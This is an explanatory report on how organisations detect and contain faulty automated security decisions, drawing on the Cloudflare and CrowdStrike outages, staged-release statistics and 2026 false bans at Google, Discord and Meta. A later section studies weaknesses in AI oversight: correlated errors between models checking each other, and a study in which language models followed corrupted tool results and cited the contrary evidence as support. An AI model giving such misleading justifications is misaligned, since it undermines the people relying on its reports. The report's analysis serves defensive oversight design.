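Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company was updating its database servers gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes external tests that could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare had also noticed a recent series of attacks that flood their targets with traffic. Its status page, which runs entirely outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both.

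| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call and concentrate on a storage service that is responding badly |
| 13:05 | They let two services bypass the current proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Confident that the bot file is the trigger, they work on restoring an earlier version |
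| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | They send the correct file to the whole network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare noticed the failure in three minutes but took more than two hours to diagnose it. Its *Code Orange* plan of December 2025 gives the length of the main failure as about two hours and ten minutes, but by this timeline it lasted three hours. A staged release would probably have shortened the diagnosis as well as limited the damage. If only the few servers with the new file had failed, the engineers would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

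### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. The *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that CrowdStrike sends out files of detection patterns between software releases so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the program. Its engineers write these patterns, which describe suspicious behaviour and are separate from Falcon's AI models.

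In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers create a detection pattern by filling in what each field of the template should match. This template had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mistake had no effect for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

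The tests had the same gap because all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in field 21, as did the patterns CrowdStrike had already released without trouble. A separate program, the validator, checked every new file, but it relied on the template's definition and was also built for 21 values.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific match in field 21. The next time Windows reported an exchange of data between programs, Falcon looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list, and crashed the machine. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the Windows installations were online again by 24 July and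 about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

A query that didn't name a database caused one outage, and a missing value caused the other. Neither began with a model misjudging an item, but wrong verdicts spread through the same channels and would have reached just as many machines.

Both companies had been more careful with software than with data. Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, but its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. CrowdStrike put each new Windows version of its program through Microsoft's certification tests, but did not release each set of patterns in stages. Taking more care with software than with data offers little protection, because a new data file can make a program take a path through its code that it has never taken before.

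### Checking the file before release

Programs usually check files from outside the company carefully but trust files from other programs inside it. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input. The invented company can do the same with every detection file, model and list that its central service produces.

The company can start by comparing the new file with the previous one. A person should review the file before release if it has duplicate entries or has grown from 60 entries to more than 200 in five minutes. The company should also load the file into the same version of the program that its machines run, and test a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike's validator couldn't have found the mistake by checking the file against the definition, because the definition correctly listed 21 values and the program supplied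 only 20.

Because a file can load correctly and still contain a bad rule, the company also runs the new rules against objects they must never flag, such as root certificates, Windows system files and its thousand most common programs. Such a test would have caught the faulty DigiCert detection.

If a file fails a check, the machines keep the last-known-good version, the most recent one that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". If no usable old version exists, the software has to fail open, which lets everything through, or fail closed, which blocks everything. Cloudflare now chooses between them for each service, and lets traffic through if its bot detection breaks. Protection gets weaker as an old file ages. If the check is faulty and rejects every update, the company could spend weeks without new detections, so it needs an alarm for files that are too old.

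### Running the new version without letting it act

In a trial run, the new version classifies live events alongside the old one, but the software only logs the new version's results. Cloudflare (2025) describes an internal system that tests new firewall rules this way before customers get them. The audit mode for new Defender detectors serves the same purpose.

Suppose the invented company's current model isolates 25 laptops in a week, and a new model would have isolated 31 in the same week, including 22 of those 25. Analysts can concentrate on the 12 cases where the models disagree, three that only the current model would isolate and nine that only the new one would. They should still read a few of the other 22, because two models trained on the same log of past verdicts may make the same mistakes.

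They also need to check what the nine new cases have in common. If seven involve the same program, and that program is on 20,000 machines, the seven alarms may be the start of a much larger error.

A new file can crash a machine even during a trial run, when the software only logs its verdicts. CrowdStrike's patterns would have crashed Windows in such a trial, because the crash happened while Falcon was evaluating the patterns. The trial therefore has to start on a few machines too. It also can't show the consequences of an action. The log would record that the software would have quarantined a driver on the backup server, but all 400 machines that depend on the server would keep working normally.

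### How many machines the first group needs

Suppose a defect hits a share p of all machines, and the company chooses n machines at random for the first group. The chance that at least one of them shows the defect is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the defect affects one machine in 2,000, a first group of 500 has a 22% chance of showing it (1 − 0.9995^500). For a 95% chance, the company needs about 6,000 machines. It can estimate this number by dividing 3 by p, the fraction of machines affected.

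| The defect hits | Machines affected out of 50,000 | Chance that 500 machines show it | Machines needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine | 50,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 99% | 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 100 | 63% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 25 | 22% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 5% | 30,000 |

The formula assumes a very large fleet. With 50,000 machines, the last two group sizes fall to about 5,600 and 22,500, because each machine tested leaves fewer untested ones that could have the defect.

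The CrowdStrike file would have crashed almost any Windows machine that ran a recent version of Falcon, so a first group of ten machines would have been enough to reveal the defect. Only rare defects require large groups, and they do less damage when they get through. If a rare defect stops 25 employees working for eight hours each, at $40 an hour, the company loses $8,000. Starting with 6,000 machines would catch most such defects, but a defect that hits every machine would then stop 6,000 people working instead of 500. The company can avoid this by releasing to several groups of increasing size.

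These figures also assume that someone recognises the defect when it appears. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons. A group of 6,000 would have about six crashes without the defect, and a defect that crashes one machine in 2,000 would add about three. But the group would have nine or more crashes on about one ordinary day in seven, so the total is weak evidence of a defect. The company needs a more specific signal, such as crashes in the security software itself, which should almost never happen. It should also keep a second group of the same size on the old version and compare the two on the same day.

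### Why a large group can still miss the defect

Choosing machines at random is inconvenient, but it can expose defects that don't affect the IT department, where many companies would start because its staff can deal with problems. Suppose the 25 machines with the defect are all laboratory computers with an unusual graphics driver. A random group of 500 still has a 22% chance of including at least one of them, while a group made up entirely of IT staff's laptops has no chance, even if it contains 6,000 machines.

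Deployment rings are successively larger groups of machines. According to CRN, David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for operating system security, said one reason for requiring security vendors to use them is to prevent "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors.

The company can do better than picking machines at random if it knows which differences matter. It might sort its machines into 40 kinds by hardware, Windows version, language and role, then take 12 of each kind, 480 in all. A defect that hits every machine of one kind is then certain to appear in this group, even if only 25 such machines exist. The company should also include each version of its own security software. Cloudflare's old proxy produced wrong scores and its new proxy crashed, so a first group containing only one of them would have missed the other problem.

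Microsoft advises customers who set up their own rings to put less valuable machines in the early ones and more valuable machines in the later ones. This limits the damage, but testing a rule on spare laptops reveals little about how it will behave on a database server. Customers can fill the early rings with the least important machine of each kind, such as one of two servers that do the same job.

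A large first ring evidently isn't enough to keep false detections from reaching customers. Microsoft's includes hundreds of thousands of employees and millions of machines, and Microsoft says it monitors false positives there. Yet the DigiCert detection reached customers in April 2026, even though the two certificates it flagged are on virtually every Windows machine. Microsoft has not said publicly whether the update skipped a stage or whether nobody recognised the alerts as false.

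### Waiting, comparing and reverting

The wait has to be long enough for the defect to appear. Suppose a rule wrongly flags a program that is installed on one machine in 2,000 and runs once a day, at different times on different machines. In the first hour, the program will run on only one machine in 48,000. A group of 6,000 machines therefore has a 12% chance of showing the defect in the first hour, compared with 95% over a full day. No practical wait for a malware rule will cover programs that run only at the end of the month, so the company should run those on test machines instead.

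Before the release begins, the company decides which conditions will trigger a rollback. Otherwise someone under pressure may explain away each bad sign. At Cloudflare, each team defines in advance which measurements count as success, how the release proceeds and what happens if it fails. If a step fails, the software reverts the change automatically and can page the team. Some services accept more false alarms from the checks on a release to catch smaller faults, which is reasonable when the release is easy to restart.

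For an ordinary detection rule, the invented company might use this schedule:

| Machines | What the new rule may do | Wait | Revert automatically if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Log its verdicts | 30 minutes | The security software crashes once, or the rule flags a protected object |
| 500 | Log its verdicts | 1 hour | The rule flags the same program on five machines |
| The same 500 | Act | 1 hour | Analysts reverse two of its actions |
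| 6,000 | Act | 90 minutes | It isolates twice as many machines as the old version does in the comparison group |
| 50,000 | Act | None | The circuit breaker trips |

The third condition depends on analysts reviewing actions within the hour, so the company should only start this stage when they are on duty. The fourth needs a minimum number of isolations, because two instead of one would mean little. A genuine outbreak could trigger the second condition, and an analyst would then have to override it. If a new model completely replaces an old one, the company should wait days instead of hours, because the new model may classify any file differently.

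The schedule delays each rule by four hours but doesn't limit how many rules the company can release. While one rule is on 6,000 machines, the next can already be on 50. Cloudflare releases changes to one of its services in overlapping waves, and started more than 50 releases in seven days. Each version still has to pass separately, because in the November outage a good file could follow a bad one, and the next could be bad again.

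Reverting stops the new rule, but it doesn't reconnect a laptop or restore a deleted file. The company has to undo those actions separately.

### Delay against exposure to new threats

During the four hours, most machines lack the new rule, so an attack it would have stopped may succeed. Suppose the company receives four updates a day, or 1,460 a year, and one in 1,000 contains a defect that would cost $4.25 million, as in the earlier example of an update stopped after 30 minutes. If the first group catches the defect, the company avoids about 99% of that cost. Staging then saves about $4,200 per update on average, or $6.1 million a year.

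If a successful attack costs $1 million, staging is worthwhile as long as the delay lets in fewer than about six additional attacks a year. If one update in 10,000 is defective, the limit falls to about three additional attacks every five years. A company with few valuable targets would still accept the delay, but a hospital or a bank might shorten it.

The defect rates are invented, and vendors don't normally publish theirs. The exposure may also be growing. Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks* reports that AI is shortening the time between when a vulnerability is discovered and when it is exploited. Microsoft now recommends deploying Windows updates faster and with more automation, but still in phases.

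The company can release some rules faster than others. A rule that matches the fingerprint of one malicious file can only flag identical copies of that file. If a search finds no copies on the 50,000 machines, the company can run the rule on the first 50 for half an hour to check whether the update crashes anything, then release it to all the rest. A rule that describes suspicious behaviour could match thousands of legitimate programs, so it should go through every stage.

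Microsoft suggests applying detection updates less often to the most critical servers. This protects them from a bad update, but it also leaves the machines attackers most want with the oldest protection and delays corrections. Updating these servers a few hours after the last ordinary stage would avoid most defects without leaving them days behind.

### A separate path for emergencies

Four hours can be too long to wait in an emergency. Cloudflare was responding to one when it had its second outage, on 5 December 2025. Researchers had disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To let its firewall examine more of each request, Cloudflare increased the amount the firewall could hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. It released this change gradually, and it caused no outage.

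During the release, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch that reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule, which starts another set of rules. The old proxy skipped the rule correctly, but failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced.

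Cloudflare says the affected customers account for about 28% of its web traffic. The change went out at 08:47 UTC, automated alerts followed three minutes later, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The faulty code had been there for years. The engineers had turned off a tool in the system that tests new rules without enforcing them, so even removing a safeguard can be risky.

In this case, the minor change skipped the stages that the urgent one went through. The invented company should therefore reserve its emergency path for the change that stops the attack and send side changes through the ordinary stages. Two people, including one who did not write the rule, should approve each use of the emergency path.

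An emergency release also needs at least one stage. The company could send the rule to 50 machines of different kinds, wait ten minutes, and then send it to the rest. If the 50 machines are representative, there is a 95% chance that this test will reveal any given defect that affects at least one machine in 17. That test would have been enough to catch the CrowdStrike file, and ten minutes is only a third of the average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported for 2025. The rule should expire after a day unless it has passed the ordinary checks.

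Reverting to an earlier version can usually skip the wait, because that version has already run on every machine. Turning a model or rule off may not be as safe, because it can put the system into a state it has never been in, as Cloudflare's kill switch did to its proxy. A company should therefore try its own kill switch on test machines, with every type of rule, before needing to use it.

### What vendors have changed since

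Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, through a system called Snapstone that monitors the effects and reverts the change if something goes wrong. If the oversized bot file appeared again, the proxy would reject it and keep using the old one. Cloudflare expects it would detect the problem while only a small percentage of traffic was at risk.

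Cloudflare has also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and it updates the copy for non-paying customers first. This protects the customers who depend on it most, but a defect in a feature that only paying customers use would not appear in the first group. Automated code reviews now flag the kind of unhandled error that crashed FL2. This account of the changes comes from Cloudflare itself, and the best test of them will be how far the next bad file spreads.

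CrowdStrike made the program supply all 21 values and check the length of the list before reading from it. It also added tests with a specific value in every field. New patterns now go to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a wait after each step to measure their effect. Customers can choose where and when they receive the patterns. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

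Microsoft requires similar practices from security vendors in its partner programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must release updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response procedures. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new requirements.

The requirements are hard for customers to check. Microsoft's public list of membership criteria, apparently written before the new rules, includes meeting "all program requirements" but doesn't spell them out, and members sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some vendors publish their own procedures. Total Defense describes internal testing, a limited pilot, a gradual release that depends on measurements of machine health, and then a broad release. ThreatDown lists phased releases, a way to roll back updates, and a kill switch. A customer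 should ask how large the first group is, how long the vendor waits, and whether detection content goes through the same stages as software.

Microsoft is also trying to reduce the damage from a faulty update. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release of a Windows 11 platform that lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel, so a crash is less likely to take down the whole machine. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in the first quarter of 2027, alongside its existing kernel protection, and that Microsoft has not banned security vendors from the kernel.

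The platform should make another outage like CrowdStrike's less likely, but ilsoftware.it points out that a security product outside the kernel can still apply wrong rules. Defender's detection updates apply only to components outside the kernel, and one of those updates still removed DigiCert's root certificates.

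## How to notice an error in time

A defect that gets through every stage of a release reaches all 50,000 machines, and the damage then depends on how soon someone notices. Some errors cause a burst of containment actions, which software can count. The company has to search for errors that cause no burst, such as when a model closes an alert about a real attack or leaves a payroll file without a label.

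### Counting containment actions

Suppose the invented company's software takes 20 containment actions on a normal day, counting isolated machines, disabled accounts and quarantined files together. If the actions are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events that occur separately. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 4.5. A common place for an alarm is three standard deviations above the average:

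20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

The software should therefore halt when it takes more than 33 actions in a day, which happens by chance on about one day in 370. It should keep a running count, because a faulty update that isolates one machine a minute would pass 33 in about half an hour, long before anyone reads a daily report.

An alarm for unusually low counts is also useful, because no employee will call the help desk when a detector stops working. A day with eight or fewer actions happens by chance about once in 16 months, so it may be a sign of this failure.

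The total can hide a fault in one rule. If 40 rules produce the 20 daily actions, each rule averages one action every two days. A faulty rule that causes six in a day raises the total only to about 26, which looks normal. Yet across all 40 rules, a single rule would reach six in a day by chance only about once in five years. The company should therefore keep a separate count for each rule, and for each model version, since two versions run side by side during a staged release.

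Real attacks also violate the assumption that actions are independent. A phishing campaign that fools 15 employees can trigger 15 actions with a single origin, so real counts vary more than the formula predicts. If the company's past daily counts have a standard deviation of 9, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would be at 47. An alarm at 33 would then go off about every two weeks, and staff would soon ignore it.

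### Telling a faulty update from an outbreak

A high count shows that something unusual is happening, but malware and a bad detection rule can produce the same number. Cloudflare's engineers lost time this way when they mistook an internal fault for an attack.

When unrelated machines suddenly raise the same alert, a faulty update may be the cause. Infected machines usually have something in common, such as an email, a shared folder or a stolen login, and the infections spread over minutes or hours. A faulty update affects machines that share nothing else. If a laboratory computer, a receptionist's laptop and a server in another country all flag the same program within five minutes, and the program has been on them for two years, the cause is probably the update. An attacker who controls the company's software distribution could produce a similar pattern, so the SOC still has to check. Showing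 the release time of every rule and model on the same chart as the alert counts helps the SOC spot a faulty update.

Releases from quarantine are better evidence, but they depend on prompt review, as do the reversals that trip a circuit breaker. If analysts normally reverse one action in ten, they will reverse at least seven out of 20 by chance only about once in 400 batches.

Calls to the help desk can reveal an error sooner. If employees normally report four blocked programs or accounts an hour, 11 in an hour would be unusual. The SOC can notice the increase only if the help desk records these calls under a common category and passes on the count. The help desk also needs a list of that day's updates, so its staff don't tell callers to reinstall Windows when the cause is a bad detection.

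### Reading a sample of closed alerts

Neither the action count nor the help desk reveals an attack that a triage model has dismissed, so someone has to read closed alerts. Suppose the model closes 10,000 a day and 10 of them are attacks. If analysts read a random sample of 300, each attack has a 3% chance of being in it, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.97^10 = 26%.

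After ten days the chance rises to 95%, but by then the model has closed 100 attacks. To reach 95% in one day, analysts would have to read about 2,600 alerts, five times as many as the invented company's SOC can review.

Even if a sample of 300 alerts contains no attacks, attacks could still make up as much as 1% of all alerts, or 100 a day. A month of daily samples without an attack lowers that limit to about three a day. All these figures assume that analysts recognise every attack they review. If they recognise only half, the daily chance of finding one falls from 26% to 14%.

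The company can improve its chances by reading more of the alerts that the model is likely to get wrong, such as those it closed after empty searches, which Tsegai and colleagues linked to missed attacks. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 closed alerts had only empty search results, and six of the ten attacks are among them. Reading 200 of those and 100 of the rest gives a 75% chance of finding at least one attack, with no extra work. The company still needs to read the 100 because the next model version may make mistakes on other kinds of alerts.

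Another method is to plant harmless imitations of known attacks and see which of the resulting alerts the model closes. If it closes five out of 20, it probably misses between a tenth and a half of attacks like these. The estimate is rough, but reviewers read far fewer alerts than they would with a random sample. The method doesn't cover attacks that nobody thought to imitate.

### Why human reviewers miss errors

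Sampling and review both depend on people, who can fail by ignoring an automated aid or by relying on it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation researchers call the first failure disuse, which false alarms often cause, and the second misuse.

Alert fatigue is a form of disuse. After hundreds of false alarms, analysts read faster or stop reading. At the precision of 0.9% in the earlier example, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so a manager who judged analysts by their share of correct decisions could not tell the careless from the careful. The 99% figure also appears in the title of *99% False Positives*, a 2022 study of SOC analysts' views on alarms, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites.

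Automation bias is a form of misuse and leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy server. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of medical software, which found that doctors and nurses made errors of commission after incorrect advice. The review also found that how the advice was presented and how much effort people put into checking it both played a part.

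Evidence about SOC analysts is thinner and partly opinion. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC practitioners ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination (invented facts). They worried mostly that a trusted model might miss attacks, whereas SOCs in earlier studies worried mostly about false alarms. Many still wanted to adopt the models because of competitive pressure. The paper calls for an experiment comparing senior and junior analysts, with and without a model's help, under time pressure.

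*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted answers to tickets. The companion and the analysts reached the same verdict on 72 tickets and opposite verdicts on seven. In all seven, the companion had called the activity malicious, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Six of these cases were ambiguous. In the other, the companion made a clear mistake by treating a malware sample mentioned in the alert's documentation as if it were on the machine.

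This shows that analysts can resist a false alarm, but not whether they would resist a false "benign", because none of the conflicts involved one. The 72 matching verdicts might also include some in which the analyst accepted a mistake.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a design that can separate these effects. In the study, 167 security analysts, divided into three groups, each judged 25 emails. One group saw the emails in random order. Another saw them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but without the verdicts. The third saw the same order with each verdict, a short reason, and a statement of how often the agent is right. The invented company could run a smaller version. If analysts who see a wrong verdict make more mistakes than analysts who see the same email without it, the difference measures automation bias.

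Analysts in the trial were told that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Together with the agent's detection rate of 80%, these figures imply that about five of every 25 emails are malicious. Of those 25, the agent flags five, four of them correctly, and labels one attack harmless. In the commercial product, analysts don't see the emails that the agent labels harmless, so even a perfect analyst would miss one attack in five.

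*Trusting the Tool* reports that reviewers are less likely to over-rely on software if they are asked for their own decision before they see the software's, which is fairly easy to arrange. Explanations are less dependable, because they can increase overreliance and reduce it only when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A link to the exact log entry is therefore probably more useful than a fluent paragraph. The company could hide the model's verdict from people reviewing its daily sample of 300 alerts, where independent judgement is most important and the extra time is least of a problem.

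### Why a second model is a weak check

A SOC without enough analysts may be tempted to have one model check another. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. If each misses a share p of attacks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The table assumes that each model misses 30% of attacks, and applies correlations that researchers measured in other tasks.

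| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Attacks that both models miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent models | 9% |
| 0.24 | Different models that judge the quality of answers | 14% |
| 0.38 | Two versions of one model that judge answers | 17% |
| 0.77 | Three leading models that forecast events | 25% |

The two middle figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which compared versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second version was worth only about 0.11 of an independent judge.

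The highest figure, 0.77, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from an older study. Forecasting may also exaggerate the problem, since a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. A SOC would need to measure its own models before expecting a similar figure.

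Correlation matters even more for rare errors. If two models each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files and their errors have a correlation of 0.24, both will wrongly flag the same file about 25 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Voting among several models has the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* examined 319 questions that a majority of model judges had got wrong. Removing one group of judges with similar errors made the majority correct on 150 of them, and on 214 of 523 in another dataset. In those cases, the similar judges had outvoted the ones that were right.

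Better models don't necessarily avoid making the same mistakes as each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate or shared a developer or base architecture. Using a second model from another company therefore helps somewhat.

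Using a different type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all the confident errors that one of the decision models made. The paper does not establish why. Both types may have applied the criteria too literally, learned the same habits in training, or lacked the human graders' unwritten conventions.

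*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested how language models handle conflicting evidence in a task closer to security work. The models received the outputs of several analysis tools, some deliberately corrupted. When they followed a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. The researchers then added a check that compared each network connection with similar known examples. In 307 cases, one version of the system adopted the corrupted label although the check supported the correct one, and most of its explanations cited the check as support for the wrong answer. A fixed rule based on the check's output never made this mistake.

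An additional checking model is still worth having in some designs, such as Tsegai and colleagues' system with a separate challenger. The company can measure the benefit on its own alerts. For example, the checking model is hardly worth running if analysts find 20 attacks that the main model dismissed and it catches only three of them.

### When the people affected raise the alarm

When an organisation's internal checks miss an error, it learns of the error from the people it has locked out. This happened at several large online services in 2026.

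On the evening of 4 August, owners of sites on Google's Blogger service began receiving removal notices under its malware policy, according to PPC Land's *Blogger owners face 89 day deletion clock as Google malware flags misfire* (2026). Some of the sites had operated for more than ten years. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reports that a post on Google's forum drew over 200 replies and more than 500 votes from users with the same question. The user who wrote the post already suspected misclassification by automated systems.

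Google confirmed on 5 August that a bug had flagged some sites for less than a day. *Google Restores Blogger Sites After Malware False Positives* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a day later that Google had begun restoring them. Hundreds of sites were affected according to the reports, but Google gave no number.

The notice made owners responsible for getting the error corrected. Their dashboards showed an 89-day countdown to permanent deletion, and SC Media's *Google mistakenly locks hundreds of Blogger websites* explains that the blogs could be deleted if owners didn't appeal. Someone who no longer checked an old blog or email account might never have appealed. SC Media also reports that some blogs came back and then disappeared again. Counting sites that were flagged again after staff restored them would reveal this kind of fault.

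At Discord, a messaging service, the software didn't carry out human reviewers' decisions. Discord compares images with known harmful material. According to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), such systems often use perceptual hashing, which shrinks an image to a coarse greyscale version and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours, so that similar images get similar codes. Chessboards and screenshots of video game inventories set off Discord's system, perhaps because shrinking them leaves little except the grid.

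Discord meant to pause a user's uploads until a person had reviewed the image. A bug made the software ban the account instead and stopped it from lifting the ban after a reviewer had cleared the user. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes Discord's count of about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 onwards and 200 more over a weekend in early July. According to GMX, Discord's technology chief put the figures at about 8,000 and 200. Windows Central also mentions a note by other users on Discord's post that disputes whether everyone got their account back.

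About 8,000 bans over two months is well over 100 a day, which may not stand out on a service with more than 200 million monthly users. But counting the accounts that were still banned an hour after a reviewer had cleared them would have exposed the bug almost immediately, because that count should always be close to zero. The invented company can run the same check on laptops that analysts have released and files whose labels they have corrected.

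Google's account lockouts show that how quickly an error is corrected can depend on who complains. On 28 November 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan reported that he had lost his Google account. Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026) reports that he had been reactivating a little-used account to redeem a free trial. His post reached millions of people, Google DeepMind employees intervened, and he regained access in less than 17 hours. Google called the lockout a false positive from software that detects hijacked or abused accounts.

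Google says such errors are rare but gives no number. In TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, other users said that appeals were largely automated and that they had lost decades of data. These reports are hard to verify, but someone without contacts at Google or a large following would have had only the appeal to rely on.

Google is letting more users unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message. Users can still appeal when verification doesn't work, according to the Google statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* The invented company could offer employees a similar option, so that a false alarm would last minutes. But if employees unlock their own accounts, analysts no longer see the mistakes, so the company has to count each self-release as a possible false positive of the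 rule that caused the lockout.

### An automated reversal at Instagram

An automatic check can also find an error. On 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests in the United States, Meta's software took the "No Kings" movement's Instagram account offline. *Meta apologises for 'No Kings' Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the account was offline for more than an hour. Meta said its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, which looked like bot activity.

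The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings' Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes Meta as saying that an automated re-review an hour later found the mistake and restored the account. Meta has not explained what the re-review did differently. The end of the burst of activity may have helped. If so, waiting an hour and checking again would be a simple safeguard against other errors that depend on a temporary condition. It wouldn't help when applying the same rule to the same file produces the same result.

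The re-review also reversed only part of the action. The account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and came back after roughly 90 minutes, but the organisers couldn't post until after 5 p.m., according to Popular Information's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*. A monitor that checked only whether the page was visible would have recorded the incident as over while the organisers still couldn't post.

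Meta changed its explanation for the suspension. It first cited posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency, as TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* reports. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in 24 hours, and Meta then gave the explanation about reading. They rejected that too, and critics suspected political motives. Meta has published no logs that would settle the matter. If a company recorded the rule, the model version and the evidence behind each action, it could give one correct answer from the start.

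### The dispute over Meta's appeals

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. Meta flagged her accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

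More than 60,000 users have petitioned Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. One comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* describes automated appeals that return the same confirmation each time, with no human involved. It adds that a ban on a personal account can also suspend linked business pages and advertising accounts, so one wrong verdict can affect much more than one account.

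Meta employees raised similar concerns in November 2026. They said that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds and that the automated tools handle nuance poorly, especially outside English. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, though some of the increase may come from more people reporting to the group.

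The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has taken up permanent account bans in a case from 2025. Meta was too lenient at first. It removed a post that abused a journalist, but it identified threats of violence against her and disabled the account, which had more than 70,000 followers, only after a second review. The journalist got the case escalated for that review by complaining to Meta employees she knew. As with Google, the error was corrected through a personal contact, though the ordinary complaint process should have been enough.

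Meta answers that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Its spokesman also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. Both claims could be true without answering the complaints. If staff were wrong in 10% of decisions, the new tools would be wrong in 8.7%, and would make more mistakes in total if they made over 15% more decisions than staff. The average also doesn't show how the tools perform in each language, or how often they correct a wrong ban on appeal. If a similar model reviews the appeal, it may well repeat the mistake.

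Meta could settle much of this by publishing the share of appeals that people and software each uphold, including results from a random sample reviewed by both. Until then, its 13% figure is weak evidence for removing people from appeals, though it is a fair reason to let software make more of the original decisions.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects some of the people in these cases. It gives them the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give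 their point of view and contest the decision.

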